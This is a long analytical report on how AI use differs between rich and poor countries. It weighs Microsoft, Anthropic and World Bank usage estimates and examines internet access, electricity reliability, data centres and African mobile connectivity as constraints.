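Nobody keeps records of AI comparable to the counts of tractors and tonnes of steel available to Comin and Mestieri, so researchers estimate AI use from data that companies collect for other purposes. Microsoft starts from activity on Windows computers, Anthropic from conversations with its chatbot Claude, and the World Bank from visits to chatbot websites. All three find that people in rich countries use AI more, but their estimates of the gap differ, and the differences are enormous for the poorest countries.

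### Microsoft's estimate of how many people use AI

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI tool during a given period. Microsoft starts with the share of Windows users who visit any of 19 AI sites and apps, excluding people who are active for less than 90 minutes a month. It multiplies this by the estimated share of people who have a computer or tablet. It then adds phone users, assuming that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide their web use in general.

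Suppose 30 per cent of a country's Windows users use AI, and 40 per cent of its working-age people have a computer. Then 12 per cent of working-age people use AI on a computer. If phones and computers carry equal amounts of web traffic, the share using AI on a phone is also 12 per cent. Misra and colleagues treat AI use on the two devices as independent, so 12 per cent of 12 per cent, or about 1.4 per cent, use it on both. Counting these people only once gives a total of 22.6 per cent.

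Microsoft groups countries into a Global North and a Global South, roughly the richer and poorer countries, rather than by World Bank income group. The table's figures for 2025 and early 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second-quarter 2026 figures come from a Chinese summary of Microsoft's September report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

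| Period | Global North, per cent | Global South, per cent | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Between late 2025 and early 2026, the gap in AI use between the North and the South widened both in percentage points and as a ratio. Microsoft says use in the North grew more than twice as fast, which is true in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3). Relative to its starting level, use grew by 11 per cent in the North and 9 per cent in the South. In the next quarter, relative growth was slightly faster in the South, though the gap in percentage points still widened. Over the whole period, the ratio of use in the North to use in the South hardly changed.

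The gap in percentage points normally widens early in the life of a technology, even if every country eventually catches up. If two countries follow the same path a few years apart, the gap grows while the leader's use rises steeply and closes once it levels off. The ratio of the North's rate of use to the South's is more informative in the long run. If it stayed at 1.78 until 90 per cent of people in the North used AI, only about half of people in the South would do so. Comin and Mestieri found this pattern of early arrival and light use for older technologies. Little more than a year of data is too little to show whether AI will follow that pattern or the South will catch up. At its recent pace, the South would reach the North's current level in four or five years.

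About two-thirds of the people Microsoft counts as AI users are in the South. This estimate is based on the world average of 18.8 per cent, which implies that only about a fifth of working-age people live in the North.

### Where Microsoft's figures are weakest

Data from Windows computers are a poor measure of AI use in countries where most people go online by phone. A person in Niger who owns a computer is probably richer and better educated than her neighbours who go online by phone, but the method assumes she is no more likely to use AI.

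Misra and colleagues also set a floor on computer ownership, because they thought estimates for countries with few computers would otherwise be unrealistically low. They rescaled the number of devices per person so that the country with the fewest counted as if 10 per cent of its people had one. If the true figure were 2 per cent, this step alone would make estimated AI use there about five times too high.

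Many of the poorest countries have no estimate of their own. Of the 147 economies in the study, 36 had too little data or too few people, so Misra and colleagues gave them a regional average. Niger, Nigeria, Ghana and Mali are all listed at 8.71 per cent, although Ghana's income per person is more than three times Niger's, so the figures cannot be used to tell whether Nigerians use AI more than their neighbours do.

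The European data have a different problem, which is that many Europeans refuse to share their data with Microsoft. When a country's sharing rate is below average, the researchers blend its AI use figure with the world average. If the sharing rate is half the average, the two figures get equal weight, so an observed 40 per cent becomes 27.5 per cent when the world average is 15 per cent. Use in some rich countries may therefore be higher than reported. Data are also limited for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

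Misra and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.83 between countries' AI use and income per person, where 1 would mean that both measures put countries in the same order. Some of the correlation comes from the method, which multiplies by computer ownership, because richer people own more computers. The floor and the regional averages probably weaken the correlation by raising the estimates for the poorest countries.

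### Claude use and income

Anthropic's Economic Index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people. A country with 2 per cent of Claude use and 1 per cent of working-age people scores 2, and a score of 1 means that use is proportional to working-age population. The index comes from records of conversations, so Anthropic does not have to extrapolate from computers to phones. But it excludes people who use other chatbots instead, and countries such as China and Russia, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. It also measures the amount of use, so a programmer who talks to Claude all day counts for far more than a student who asks one question a week.

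Anthropic found that a country with 1 per cent more income per person tends to have about 0.7 per cent more use per person, an elasticity of about 0.7. By this estimate, a country twice as rich as another would be expected to have about 1.6 times as much use per person, and one ten times as rich about five times as much.

An elasticity below 1 means poorer countries use more Claude relative to their incomes. In the second example, the poorer country has a tenth of the income but a fifth of the use. For older technologies, Comin and Mestieri's evidence suggested an elasticity above 1. The comparison is rough because their estimates follow countries over time, while Anthropic compares countries at one moment. Still, one would expect use of a product with a free version to rise less steeply with income.

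The relationship between income and Claude use is an average over very different countries. The economist Ilan Strauss found that income explains little of the difference in use among middle-income countries. Correlations tend to weaken over a narrower range of incomes, but the richest middle-income countries still have about twelve times the income per person of the poorest. An elasticity of 0.7 would therefore predict nearly six times the use.

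Microsoft's data contain similar exceptions. In mid-2025 Jamaica and Paraguay had similar incomes per person, at $6,840 and $6,276, and similar shares of people online, but 22 per cent of working-age Jamaicans used AI, compared with 10 per cent of working-age Paraguayans. Jordan was slightly poorer than Indonesia but had more than twice the rate of use. If Strauss is right, income growth alone would be a slow and unreliable way for such countries to catch up, and something other than income must be holding some of them back.

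### Visits to ChatGPT

*Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu and Wang, 2024), a World Bank study using web traffic estimates from the company Semrush, found that middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its release. No older technology in Comin and Mestieri's data reached so many poorer countries so quickly. However, middle-income countries contain most of the world's people, so their share of the traffic was smaller than their share of the population.

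Little of this early spread reached the poorest countries, according to later World Bank figures. In April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. Because these figures cover only people who are online, a lack of internet connections cannot directly explain the difference, but slow or expensive connections could.

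Web traffic data miss people who use an app, which matters most where people mainly go online by phone. The ChatGPT figures also leave out rival chatbots. Misra and colleagues point out that a few heavy users can distort the results in very small countries, and that Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis topped the World Bank's ranking.

The World Bank and Microsoft figures for low-income countries are hard to reconcile. About 27 per cent of people there are online, so the World Bank's figure of 0.7 per cent of internet users is about two people in every thousand. Microsoft's estimates for low-income African countries in mid-2025 are mostly between 6 and 11 per cent of working-age people, at least thirty times as high. Microsoft counts more tools, including DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot that it thinks is two to four times as popular in Africa as elsewhere, but that could explain only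 a small part of the difference.

Some of Microsoft's figures look implausible when compared with internet access. If 6.4 per cent of working-age people in Burundi used AI, that would be 55 per cent of everyone online there, a higher rate than the 46 per cent in Norway. The Burundian figure is an East African average divided by Burundi's very low internet use, and the floor on computer ownership may also have raised it. The true rate in the poorest countries probably lies between the two sources' estimates, but these are too far apart for anyone to say confidently yet how many people in a country like Niger use AI. The evidence is better for middle-income countries, where Microsoft has more data.

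### How much of the gap comes from internet access?

Microsoft's report for early 2026 sets AI use beside three things that people usually need first.

| Share of people, per cent | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1 | 88.9 |
| Use the internet | 90.1 | 65.7 |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1 | 48.2 |
| Use AI | 27.5 | 15.4 |

In the South, AI users equal 23 per cent of people online. If internet access there rose to the North's level and the new internet users took up AI at the same rate, AI use would rise from 15.4 to roughly 21.1 per cent, closing a little under half of the 12.1-point gap. If digital skills also reached the North's level, AI use would rise to about 22.4 per cent. About 5 points would remain, because even among people with basic digital skills, those in the North are more likely to use AI.

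The calculation probably overstates the importance of internet access, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer, older and less educated than those already online, and would probably take up AI more slowly. The calculation also treats the three requirements as causes, though all three rise with income.

Misra and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to AI use is access rather than a lack of demand. In the 15 countries with the lowest internet use, out of 111 that had their own estimates, an average of 9 per cent of working-age people used AI, compared with 17 per cent across all 111. As a share of people online, however, the average was 23 per cent, against 20 per cent elsewhere. It was 34 per cent in Zambia and 33 per cent in Pakistan. Google search data offer some support for their conclusion, showing unusually high interest in ChatGPT in Pakistan, Nepal and Sri Lanka.

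This comparison is flawed because different kinds of people are online in different countries. Only about 29 per cent of Pakistanis were online, and they were probably among the country's better-educated people. Nearly everyone in Denmark is online, including people with no interest in AI. A fairer test would compare Pakistani and Danish graduates, or follow Pakistanis who have just gained a connection. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that new internet users may differ from earlier ones. The World Bank's figure of 0.7 per cent also suggests that use is low even among people already online in the poorest countries, though those countries are on average poorer than the 15 in the comparison.

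Internet access limits how many people can use online chatbots. About 35 per cent of Zambia's people are online, so the share using AI could not rise far above that without new connections.

### Fewer jobs that AI can help with

Poorer countries may also use less AI because they have less work that suits it. A chatbot can do part of the job of an office worker who writes reports, but it can only answer a farmer's questions, about a crop disease for example, and cannot weed the field. Economists measure this difference with AI exposure, the share of jobs or tasks that current AI could perform or assist. *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), a study for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that about 60 per cent of jobs were exposed in advanced economies, 40 per cent in emerging economies and 26 per cent in low-income countries.

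The share of the gap in AI use that exposure could explain depends on the data source. If use were proportional to exposure, the World Bank's figure of nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries would imply about 11 per cent in low-income ones. The actual figure was 0.7 per cent, so most of that gap must have other causes. Microsoft's ratio of about 1.8 between North and South is much closer to the exposure ratio of 1.5 (60 divided by 40). Exposure could account for much of that smaller gap, but so could internet access. The two explanations overlap because places with many office jobs usually have good connections.

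The World Bank's 2026 World Development Report concludes that lower job exposure to AI explains only part of the lag in AI use in poorer countries. Job exposure is also an imperfect guide to total use, since people ask chatbots about homework, recipes and illnesses as well as their work.

Cheaper data could quickly help people who don't use AI because they lack a connection. Among people who don't use it because it can do little in their work, cheaper data would raise use without raising income much.

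### The United Arab Emirates and Kuwait

Some of the widest differences in AI use are between countries that have no shortage of power or bandwidth. Microsoft estimated that 59.4 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) used AI in mid-2025, the highest rate in the world. Kuwait is a wealthy oil producer in the same region, and almost everyone there is online, but its rate was 17.7 per cent. Jordan's was 25.4 per cent, although its income per person is less than a seventh of Kuwait's. By early 2026 the UAE had reached 70.1 per cent, and Jassem (2026) reported in *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* that it had since widened its lead over Singapore, in second place.

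Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) credits the UAE's government for the country's AI adoption. In 2017 the government appointed the world's first minister for artificial intelligence and adopted a strategy covering nine sectors, so residents had seen AI in public services for years before ChatGPT appeared. Surveys put trust in AI at about 67 per cent in the UAE and 32 per cent in the United States.

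This explanation is plausible but hard to test with one country, and Microsoft does not compare the UAE with Kuwait. Trust explains little about the other leading countries. Microsoft reports that trust is about as low in Western Europe as in the United States, yet in early 2026 AI use was 48.6 per cent in Norway and 47.8 per cent in France, against 31.3 per cent in the United States. The United States ranked 21st despite having the leading AI companies and data centres, which shows that having them does not make the public heavy users.

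Changes within a country are more convincing evidence than differences between countries, because a country's infrastructure and income change little from year to year. In South Korea, AI use rose from 25.9 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft attributes the early part of the rise to government policy, better performance in Korean, and a craze for turning photographs into cartoons in the style of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli. All three came at about the same time, so their separate effects are uncertain. But South Korea already had excellent internet access, so new connections cannot have caused the rise.

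China's experience suggests that access to a suitable chatbot can matter as much as an internet connection. American chatbots face restrictions there. After DeepSeek released a free and capable model in January 2025, Misra and colleagues' estimate of Chinese AI use rose from 8 to 20 per cent within months. DeepSeek also did not require a credit card, which probably helped it in African countries where few people have one.

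Infrastructure therefore seems to limit how many people can use AI. Price, language, usefulness and public attitudes determine how many of those people use it. In Kuwait, something other than electricity or connectivity must be limiting use. In the poorest countries, several factors probably limit it at once.

### Schoolwork in poorer countries, leisure in richer ones

User counts also don't show what people use AI for. In Anthropic's conversation records, people in poorer countries use Claude relatively more for schoolwork, while people in richer countries use it more for personal matters and leisure.

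This could narrow the income gap. A student in Lagos who uses a chatbot to understand algebra may earn more ten years later, while someone in Oslo who uses one to plan a holiday will not. But if the student only copies the answers, she may learn less than she would have without the chatbot. Researchers cannot tell from conversation records whether she understood the algebra or just copied, and any gain in earnings would be years away.

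The pattern may also reflect who is online more than how a whole country behaves. Where only a quarter of people use the internet, students and graduates make up a large share of those who do. As cheaper phones bring older and less educated people online, schoolwork could fall as a share of use even if students' habits stay the same. Claude is also less widely known than ChatGPT, so its users in poorer countries may be unusual even among people online.

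A person who used a chatbot once to make a cartoon of her family counts as much in South Korea's rate as an engineer who relies on one all day. A small gap between countries in the number of users could therefore hide a large gap in productive use, or the reverse. Surveys of firms are a better guide to AI use at work.

### From free chatbots to paid agents

Most of this evidence comes from a time when using AI mainly meant typing questions into a free chatbot. Companies increasingly use agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, the monthly number of code changes associated with AI agents rose 28-fold, from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026, according to Microsoft. Over roughly the same period, the share of the world's working-age people using AI rose only from 15.1 to 17.8 per cent. Microsoft's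 count of AI users misses almost all of this kind of growth, and its figures do not show how much of the agents' work took place in poorer countries.

Agents also cost more to run, because a long task can require far more computing than a short answer. Suppliers increasingly charge by usage. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the number of customers paying for Microsoft's Copilot assistant by usage grew by more than 75 per cent in the quarter to September 2026. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expects businesses to pay for this usage because the agents do more valuable work.

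That reasoning works less well where wages are low. Suppose an agent charges $5 for a bookkeeping task that would take an accountant an hour. A firm that pays its accountant $40 an hour saves $35. A firm that pays $4 an hour loses $1 by using the agent, even if its power, internet connection and managers are just as good. (The prices are illustrative.)

If the firm has no accountant and cannot find one, the alternative to the agent is leaving the accounts undone, and $5 may be well worth paying, as Björkegren's argument would suggest. If the price fell to $1 a task, the agent would be worth using in both firms, and freely available models such as DeepSeek's put downward pressure on prices.

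The findings on free chatbots only partly apply to agents. People need electricity and a connection to use agents that run in distant data centres, so those who lack either one will still be excluded. But the quick spread of free chatbots through middle-income countries is weak evidence that paid agents will spread as quickly. Anthropic's elasticity of 0.7 may also be too low for agents, because a price in dollars affects firms and workers in poor countries more than the time it takes to use a free service. At today's prices, the gap between rich and poor countries is probably wider for agents than for chatbots, though no published data compare the two.

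## Power cuts in India and Africa

Electricity may be a bigger obstacle to AI use than access figures suggest. Microsoft counts 89 per cent of people in the Global South as having electricity, but such counts record whether a home has a connection, and the power may be on for only a few hours a day.

### Connections and reliable power

About 655 million people had no electricity in 2024, according to *Tracking SDG7* (2026), an analysis by the energy-access organisation Sustainable Energy for All. The International Energy Agency's count is 730 million, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Access to electricity stagnates, leaving globally 730 million in the dark* (2025). Sub-Saharan Africa had 563 million people without electricity in 2024, compared with 565 million in 2010, according to Africa Sustainability Matters' *Sub-Saharan Africa now accounts for 86% of Global electricity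 access deficit* (2026). New connections there have barely kept up with population growth. In the region's towns and cities, 83 per cent of people have electricity, compared with 33 per cent in rural areas.

In 2020, 43 per cent of people in low-income countries and 90 per cent in lower-middle-income countries had access to electricity, according to World Bank data republished on IndexMundi's *Low income* and *Lower middle income* pages. In upper-middle-income and high-income countries, nearly everyone has a connection.

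A household counts as having access to electricity if it reaches Tier 1 on a five-step scale. Our World in Data's *Share of the population with access to electricity* (2025) describes Tier 1 as enough electricity for basic lighting and charging a phone, or powering a radio, for four hours a day. The last column of the table gives rough estimates, assuming a laptop draws 30 watts and an internet router 10.

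| Tier | Hours a day | Watt-hours a day | Kilowatt-hours a year | Roughly enough for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 4.4 | Most of one smartphone charge a day |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 73 | One laptop and a router for four hours |
| 3 | 8 | 1,000 | 365 | Three laptops and a router for eight hours |
| 4 | 16 | 3,425 | 1,250 | Ten laptops and a router for eight hours |
| 5 | 23 | 8,219 | 3,000 | Thirty laptops and a router for eight hours |

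The best evidence on power reliability comes from surveys of firms. A 2025 World Bank survey of 1,043 firms in Nigeria found that frequent power cuts affected 82.5 per cent of them and internet disruptions 21.7 per cent, according to Intelpoint's *Over 8 in 10 Nigerian firms experience frequent power outages*. Energy for Growth Hub's *From death spiral to economic engine* reports that four in ten firms across sub-Saharan Africa say unreliable power damages their equipment and holds them back.

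About 71 per cent of Nigerian firms own or share a generator, compared with 63 per cent of South African firms and 39 per cent of Tanzanian ones, according to African Development Bank figures that Addeh (2026) reported in *AfDB*. The bank also estimated that power cuts cost firms 3 per cent of annual sales in Nigeria and as much as 10 per cent in Mali and Chad (Nairametrics, *Power outages cost Nigerian firms 3% of annual sales*, 2026). Generators may be one reason Nigerian firms lose a smaller share of sales, though they have to pay for fuel. Where few firms have generators, the grid may be good or firms may be too poor to buy them.

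### How much electricity AI needs

Charging a smartphone every day takes about 14 watt-hours, or 5 kilowatt-hours a year. That is slightly more than a Tier 1 connection has to provide, so a family that gets only this minimum may have to choose between charging a phone and lighting a lamp. A small solar panel can supply enough electricity for the phone.

A data centre that draws a constant 100 megawatts uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year (100 MW × 8,760 hours), enough to keep about 175 million phones charged. People need electricity where they live to charge their phones, even if the data centre is in another country.

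### How a power cut reaches the user

Someone with a charged phone can keep using a chatbot at the start of a power cut, because phone masts usually have batteries and some have diesel generators. Once these run out, everybody in range loses the signal. In an office, the router often fails first. The laptops keep running, but staff can't reach AI tools that run in data centres.

The length of each power cut matters as well as the total hours lost. Suppose an office loses ten hours of power in a month, and its laptops and router have batteries that last five hours. If the office has ten separate one-hour cuts, the staff can work through all of them. If it has one ten-hour cut, they lose five hours of work. An office with desktop computers and no backup power loses ten hours either way.

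Some uses of AI can wait until the power returns. A farmer can ask about a crop disease in the evening instead of the afternoon, but a nurse needs an answer while the patient is in the room, and a teacher needs the computers during the lesson. AI agents may be less vulnerable than chatbots in one respect, because an agent running in a foreign data centre can continue a long task while its user has no power, unless it needs files on the user's own computer.

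Global Voices' *A lack of electricity and internet access hinders AI adoption* (2026) describes sub-Saharan Africans whose sessions with AI tools cut out every ten minutes because of unstable signals, and notes that small solar panels can charge phones but can't continuously run routers and powerful computers. The article is journalism and doesn't measure how much these problems reduce AI use. The World Bank found that people use chatbots more intensively in countries with better electricity access, but this is a correlation, and it concerns access more than outages.

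Planned power cuts would allow a better test. When a utility cuts power to districts in rotation, researchers could compare AI use in districts with and without power at the same hour. They would also have to check whether people asked their questions later instead. The main causal studies of electricity measured sales, productivity and living standards, not AI use, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

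### What shortages cost Indian factories

The most thorough study of unreliable power is *How Do Electricity Shortages Affect Industry?* by Allcott, Collard-Wexler and O'Connell (2014). They combined the Indian government's estimates of shortages in each state with records of about 225,000 manufacturing plants from 1992 to 2010. A 10 per cent shortage means that utilities could not supply a tenth of the electricity customers would have bought at current prices.

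A booming economy uses more electricity and so makes shortages worse, which means that comparing years of mild and severe shortages would be misleading. In the raw data, factories' revenues were slightly higher when shortages were more severe. Allcott and colleagues therefore used changes in supply that were unrelated to demand, which they measured by the amount of water available to hydroelectric plants. They accounted for rainfall in each state because it could affect the local economy in other ways.

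With this method, a one-percentage-point rise in shortages reduced the average plant's revenue by about 1.1 per cent. Purchases of materials fell by about the same proportion, but the number of workers did not clearly change. In a simulation, the official shortage in 2005, which averaged 7.2 per cent, lowered the average plant's revenue by 5.6 per cent and its productivity by only 1.5 per cent. Allcott and colleagues caution that the official figure is a rough guide to how often factories lost power.

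Productivity fell less than revenue because factories can store most of what they use. When a textile mill loses power, the thread stays on the loom until the power returns, but the mill still has to pay for its workers and building. In the study's model, materials and electricity account for about 73 per cent of the average plant's inputs, and the other 27 per cent goes to waste during a cut. For a plant with no generator, a 7.2 per cent loss of power therefore lowers productivity by about 0.27 × 7.2, or 2 per cent.

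By the same reasoning, offices would probably do worse. If materials and electricity made up only 12 per cent of a firm's inputs, the loss would be 0.88 × 7.2, or more than 6 per cent. That assumes staff can do nothing useful without power, which is too pessimistic for people with charged laptops or paperwork to finish. But wages are the main cost in the office jobs that AI can help with most, and working time lost in a power cut cannot be saved for later.

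Generators protect large firms better than small ones. Indian firms typically paid 7 rupees per kilowatt-hour for power they generated themselves and 4.5 rupees for power from the grid. The researchers estimate that a generator with ten times the capacity costs only about seven times as much. Many small plants therefore go without one and shut down during cuts. In the simulations, small plants lost two to three times as large a share of their profits as large plants did. If the pattern holds for AI, unreliable power could widen the gap between firms within a country as well as the gap between countries.

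These estimates cover effects within about a year, and leave out small unregistered workshops and businesses that never opened because the power was unreliable. There is some evidence that industries needing a lot of electricity attracted fewer new plants when shortages were worse, but Allcott and colleagues could not establish the cause as reliably as they could for the short-run effects. They conclude that the short-run effects explain little of the productivity gap between Indian factories and those in richer countries.

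Estimates for Africa vary much more. Abeberese and colleagues (2017) surveyed more than 800 small and medium-sized manufacturers in Ghana, where utilities rationed electricity from 2012 to 2015. A World Bank brief cites an estimate that ending power cuts would raise labour productivity in such firms by 10 per cent. It also cites an estimate that firms in 14 African economies would sell 85 per cent more if their power were as reliable as South Africa's. The 85 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the African Development Bank's figures, which put losses at 3 to 10 per cent of sales, even allowing for growth that firms might have achieved with better power. So the Indian and Ghanaian results are a safer guide.

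### Free grid connections in rural Kenya

Connecting people who have never had power is a different problem from reducing power cuts. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019), in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, studied 2,289 households in 150 communities in western Kenya. All lived close enough to a transformer to get a connection, but hardly any had bought one at the normal price of $398. They randomly chose 75 communities and offered households there a lower price for eight weeks.

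Nearly every household accepted a free connection. At $171, 24 per cent did, far fewer than the government had expected, and at $284 only 7 per cent did. Supplying each connection cost $739 even if a whole community joined, but households valued one at an estimated $147 on average, based on their choices.

Lee and colleagues surveyed the households about 16 and 32 months after the connections. They found no clear effect on assets, consumption, health or children's test scores. People worked somewhat more hours and reported greater life satisfaction, but only the increase in satisfaction remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. The average gain on an index of economic outcomes was 0.02 standard deviations, and the margin of error makes a gain above about 0.14 unlikely.

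Households with new connections used only 10.8 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month, compared with about 70 for rural households that had power before the experiment and 190 for the average household in Nairobi. Most of the newly connected households were farmers who could not afford many appliances. The new connections were also unreliable. During 14 months of monitoring, 29 of the 150 transformers had long blackouts, which lasted four months on average.

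Cheap credit alone would probably not have changed the result, since even free connections had little effect. But Lee and colleagues calculated that benefits could exceed costs if incomes grew steadily, credit was available, the grid worked well and contractors stopped overcharging. The benefits might also take longer than 32 months to appear. The experiment also ended in 2017, when a charged phone was less useful than it is now.

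Over 85 per cent of households in the comparison group already had mobile phones, although most had no grid connection. Evidently people can keep a phone charged without power at home. For someone who wants to ask a chatbot a few questions a day, a grid connection would save trouble and money but might not determine whether they use AI.

### Why the two results are compatible

Indian factories already had machines, trained workers and customers, but couldn't make use of them during a power cut. Kenyan farmers gained electricity but had little to plug in. In the scarcest-input model, electricity was the binding constraint for the factories during a power cut, while the villages were constrained by something else, probably income.

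The two studies also differ in that one measures reliability for firms and the other measures access for households. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020) attribute the conflicting results of household electrification studies to differences in methods, the kind of electrification, who received it and the scope for benefits to spread to neighbours. Neither of the two studies varied electricity and a second input together, which would directly test whether they are complements.

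If the same logic applies to AI, better power should bring the largest gains to firms that already have computers and skilled staff but keep losing hours to outages. An accountancy firm in Lagos should gain more than a farming village whose people have few uses for AI and little money to act on its advice. This supports the complement hypothesis only by analogy.

### Does a country need its own data centres?

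A country with a weak grid can still use AI that runs abroad, and the distance adds little delay for a chatbot. Light travels about 200 kilometres through a fibre-optic cable in a thousandth of a second, so a question sent 10,000 kilometres and its answer together spend about a tenth of a second in the cable. The model takes much longer to write the answer.

Few data centres are in Africa. African data centres used about 1.4 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 0.3 per cent of the total for data centres worldwide, according to *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026), published by the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. A single 100-megawatt centre running constantly for a year would use more than 60 per cent of that amount. The same publication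 reports that Africa accounted for about $33 billion, or 4 per cent, of the roughly $800 billion in data centre projects that companies announced outside their home countries between 2016 and September 2025.

Aykut and colleagues argue that electricity planning helps to explain which developing countries attract foreign investment in data centres. Two of the main destinations are Malaysia, which has a national plan for its energy system, and Brazil, which gets more than 80 per cent of its electricity from renewable sources. The researchers contrast them with South Africa, where they say chronic load shedding (planned cuts that rotate between areas when supply runs short) makes power unreliable, and Viet Nam, which had shortages in 2023 and still has bottlenecks in its transmission lines.

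Four countries are too few to show that electricity made the difference. Malaysia also borders Singapore, a major business centre, and Brazil has a very large domestic market. South Africa has attracted more than $5 billion of foreign data centre projects since 2020, despite some of its worst power cuts in that period. Investors can pay for backup power, so an unreliable grid probably makes a data centre more expensive rather than impossible.

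The first of three main arguments for local data centres is that they reduce delay. A tenth of a second matters little to someone reading an answer, but it can matter in a spoken conversation, and more when software controls machinery. Aykut and colleagues therefore expect real-time uses to need computing closer to users, but large models to still be trained in a few places with abundant power.

Cost is a weaker argument for building data centres locally. Foreign AI services often charge in dollars, so they become more expensive when the local currency falls. But a local data centre needs imported chips, and large centres are cheaper to build per unit of capacity than small ones. A small country that builds its own could easily pay more for the same computing.

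The third argument is about dependence on foreign suppliers, which can raise prices or withdraw their service. A government may also not want its citizens' medical records on servers abroad. Hosting data at home helps with the records but does less to reduce dependence on suppliers, since North American companies account for more than half of the announced foreign investment, and a data centre they own would still run on imported chips and probably a foreign model.

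A data centre also competes for electricity. A 100-megawatt centre uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year, enough for 6.8 million households that each use as much as the newly connected Kenyan households. Aykut and colleagues warn that, without investment in the grid, data centres could bring more outages and higher prices for everyone else. They could also have the opposite effect, because a data centre's long contract for solar or wind power can make a new power station profitable, and the data centre's owner may pay for better transmission lines. Oregon created a separate electricity tariff for very large users so that households would not have to pay for such upgrades.

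For most low-income countries, remote access seems better for now. Chatbots work well from a distance, and the country can keep scarce power for customers who have no alternative. Local computing makes more sense in countries with spare electricity, many users or strict rules on sensitive data. Aykut and colleagues also see promise in small AI, the World Bank's name for cheap, narrow tools that can run on a phone or other local device. These tools don't need a distant data centre and depend less on the local grid, though the device still needs charging.

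### Mission 300

In 2024 the World Bank and the African Development Bank launched Mission 300, a plan to bring electricity to 300 million people in sub-Saharan Africa by 2030. By June 2026 it had connected more than 50 million people in 40 countries, according to the World Bank's *Under Mission 300, A New Way of Doing Business* (2026). These include 7.5 million in Tanzania, where people are gaining access five times as fast as before the plan, and 4.6 million in Ethiopia, where reforms made connections cheaper. In Nigeria, private companies connected more than 4.5 million.

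Xinhua's *Over 50 mln Africans connected to electricity under continental power access program* (2026) explains that the total includes people connected since July 2023, before the launch, and people connected through projects that the banks had approved earlier. The banks reply that large projects take years to deliver, so new ones alone could not meet the target. That is reasonable, but counting this way means that many of the 50 million would have gained power without Mission 300.

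Connecting 50 million people in about three years works out to roughly 17 million a year. Connecting the other 250 million by the end of 2030 would take about 55 million a year, more than three times as many. The banks say the pace has nearly doubled since the start, so the increase still needed is smaller than these averages suggest, but still large. The remaining households are also harder to reach. *Access to Electricity*, a chapter by ESMAP, the World Bank's energy programme, notes that they tend to be poor and to live in remote areas affected by conflict or displacement.

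SEforALL projects that about 592 million Africans will lack electricity in 2030, slightly more than in 2024. The projection assumes the average change between 2021 and 2024 will continue, so it would not capture most of any later acceleration under Mission 300.

Africa Confidential's *Electricity drive confronts financing gap* (2026) criticises Mission 300 for favouring governments that can attract finance over those whose people most lack power. The criticism is partly fair. Nigeria and Ethiopia have two of the three largest populations without electricity, so the plan is reaching countries where many people lack power. But South Sudan, Chad and Malawi have the lowest rates of access in the world, and the number of people without power rose in all three between 2023 and 2024.

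Mission 300's target is the number of people who gain access to electricity, not the hours of power they receive. The plan also pays for power stations and transmission lines, which could reduce outages for firms that already have a connection. If the Indian and Kenyan results are a guide, fewer outages may matter more for AI than the number of new household connections. SEforALL recommends replacing counts of connections with measures of how electricity changes people's lives.

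## Mobile networks, undersea cables and basic phones in Africa

When a woman in Niamey types a question to a chatbot, her phone sends it by radio to a nearby mast, and a fibre-optic cable or microwave link carries it across the country. Niger has no coast, so the question must cross a neighbouring country to reach an undersea cable, which takes it to a data centre, probably in Europe or North America. She also needs money for data and a phone that can go online. Most Africans now live within reach of a mast, but far fewer have such a phone and can afford the data.

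Africa's undersea cable network is improving quickly. *The Mobile Economy Africa 2026* (2026), from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, points to 2Africa, a cable system around the continent whose builders finished its core in November 2025. New cables also provide a spare route when others fail. In March 2024 four cables off Côte d'Ivoire broke, probably because of an undersea landslide. People in about a dozen countries had slow internet or none, and repairs took weeks. A break like that can cut people off from a chatbot running on distant servers even if their power and mobile masts are working.

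### Coverage and use

The coverage gap is the share of people who live in areas without at least a 3G mobile internet signal. The usage gap is the share who have a signal but do not use mobile internet on a phone of their own. The table gives figures for the end of 2024 from GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025).

| Share of people, per cent | Use mobile internet | Usage gap | Coverage gap |
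|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 25 | 65 | 10 |
| South Asia | 46 | 50 | 4 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 76 | 23 | 1 |
| North America | 81 | 18 | 1 |
| World | 58 | 38 | 4 |

By the end of 2025, mobile networks covered 92 per cent of people in Africa, but 28 per cent used mobile internet on their own devices, according to EconoTimes' *Africa's Mobile Internet Use Trails Coverage by 64%, GSMA Says* (2026). Extending networks to everyone else would raise use only to about 30 per cent if the newly covered people went online at the same rate as those already covered. Use would rise to about 71 per cent if people who already have a signal went online at the East Asian rate.

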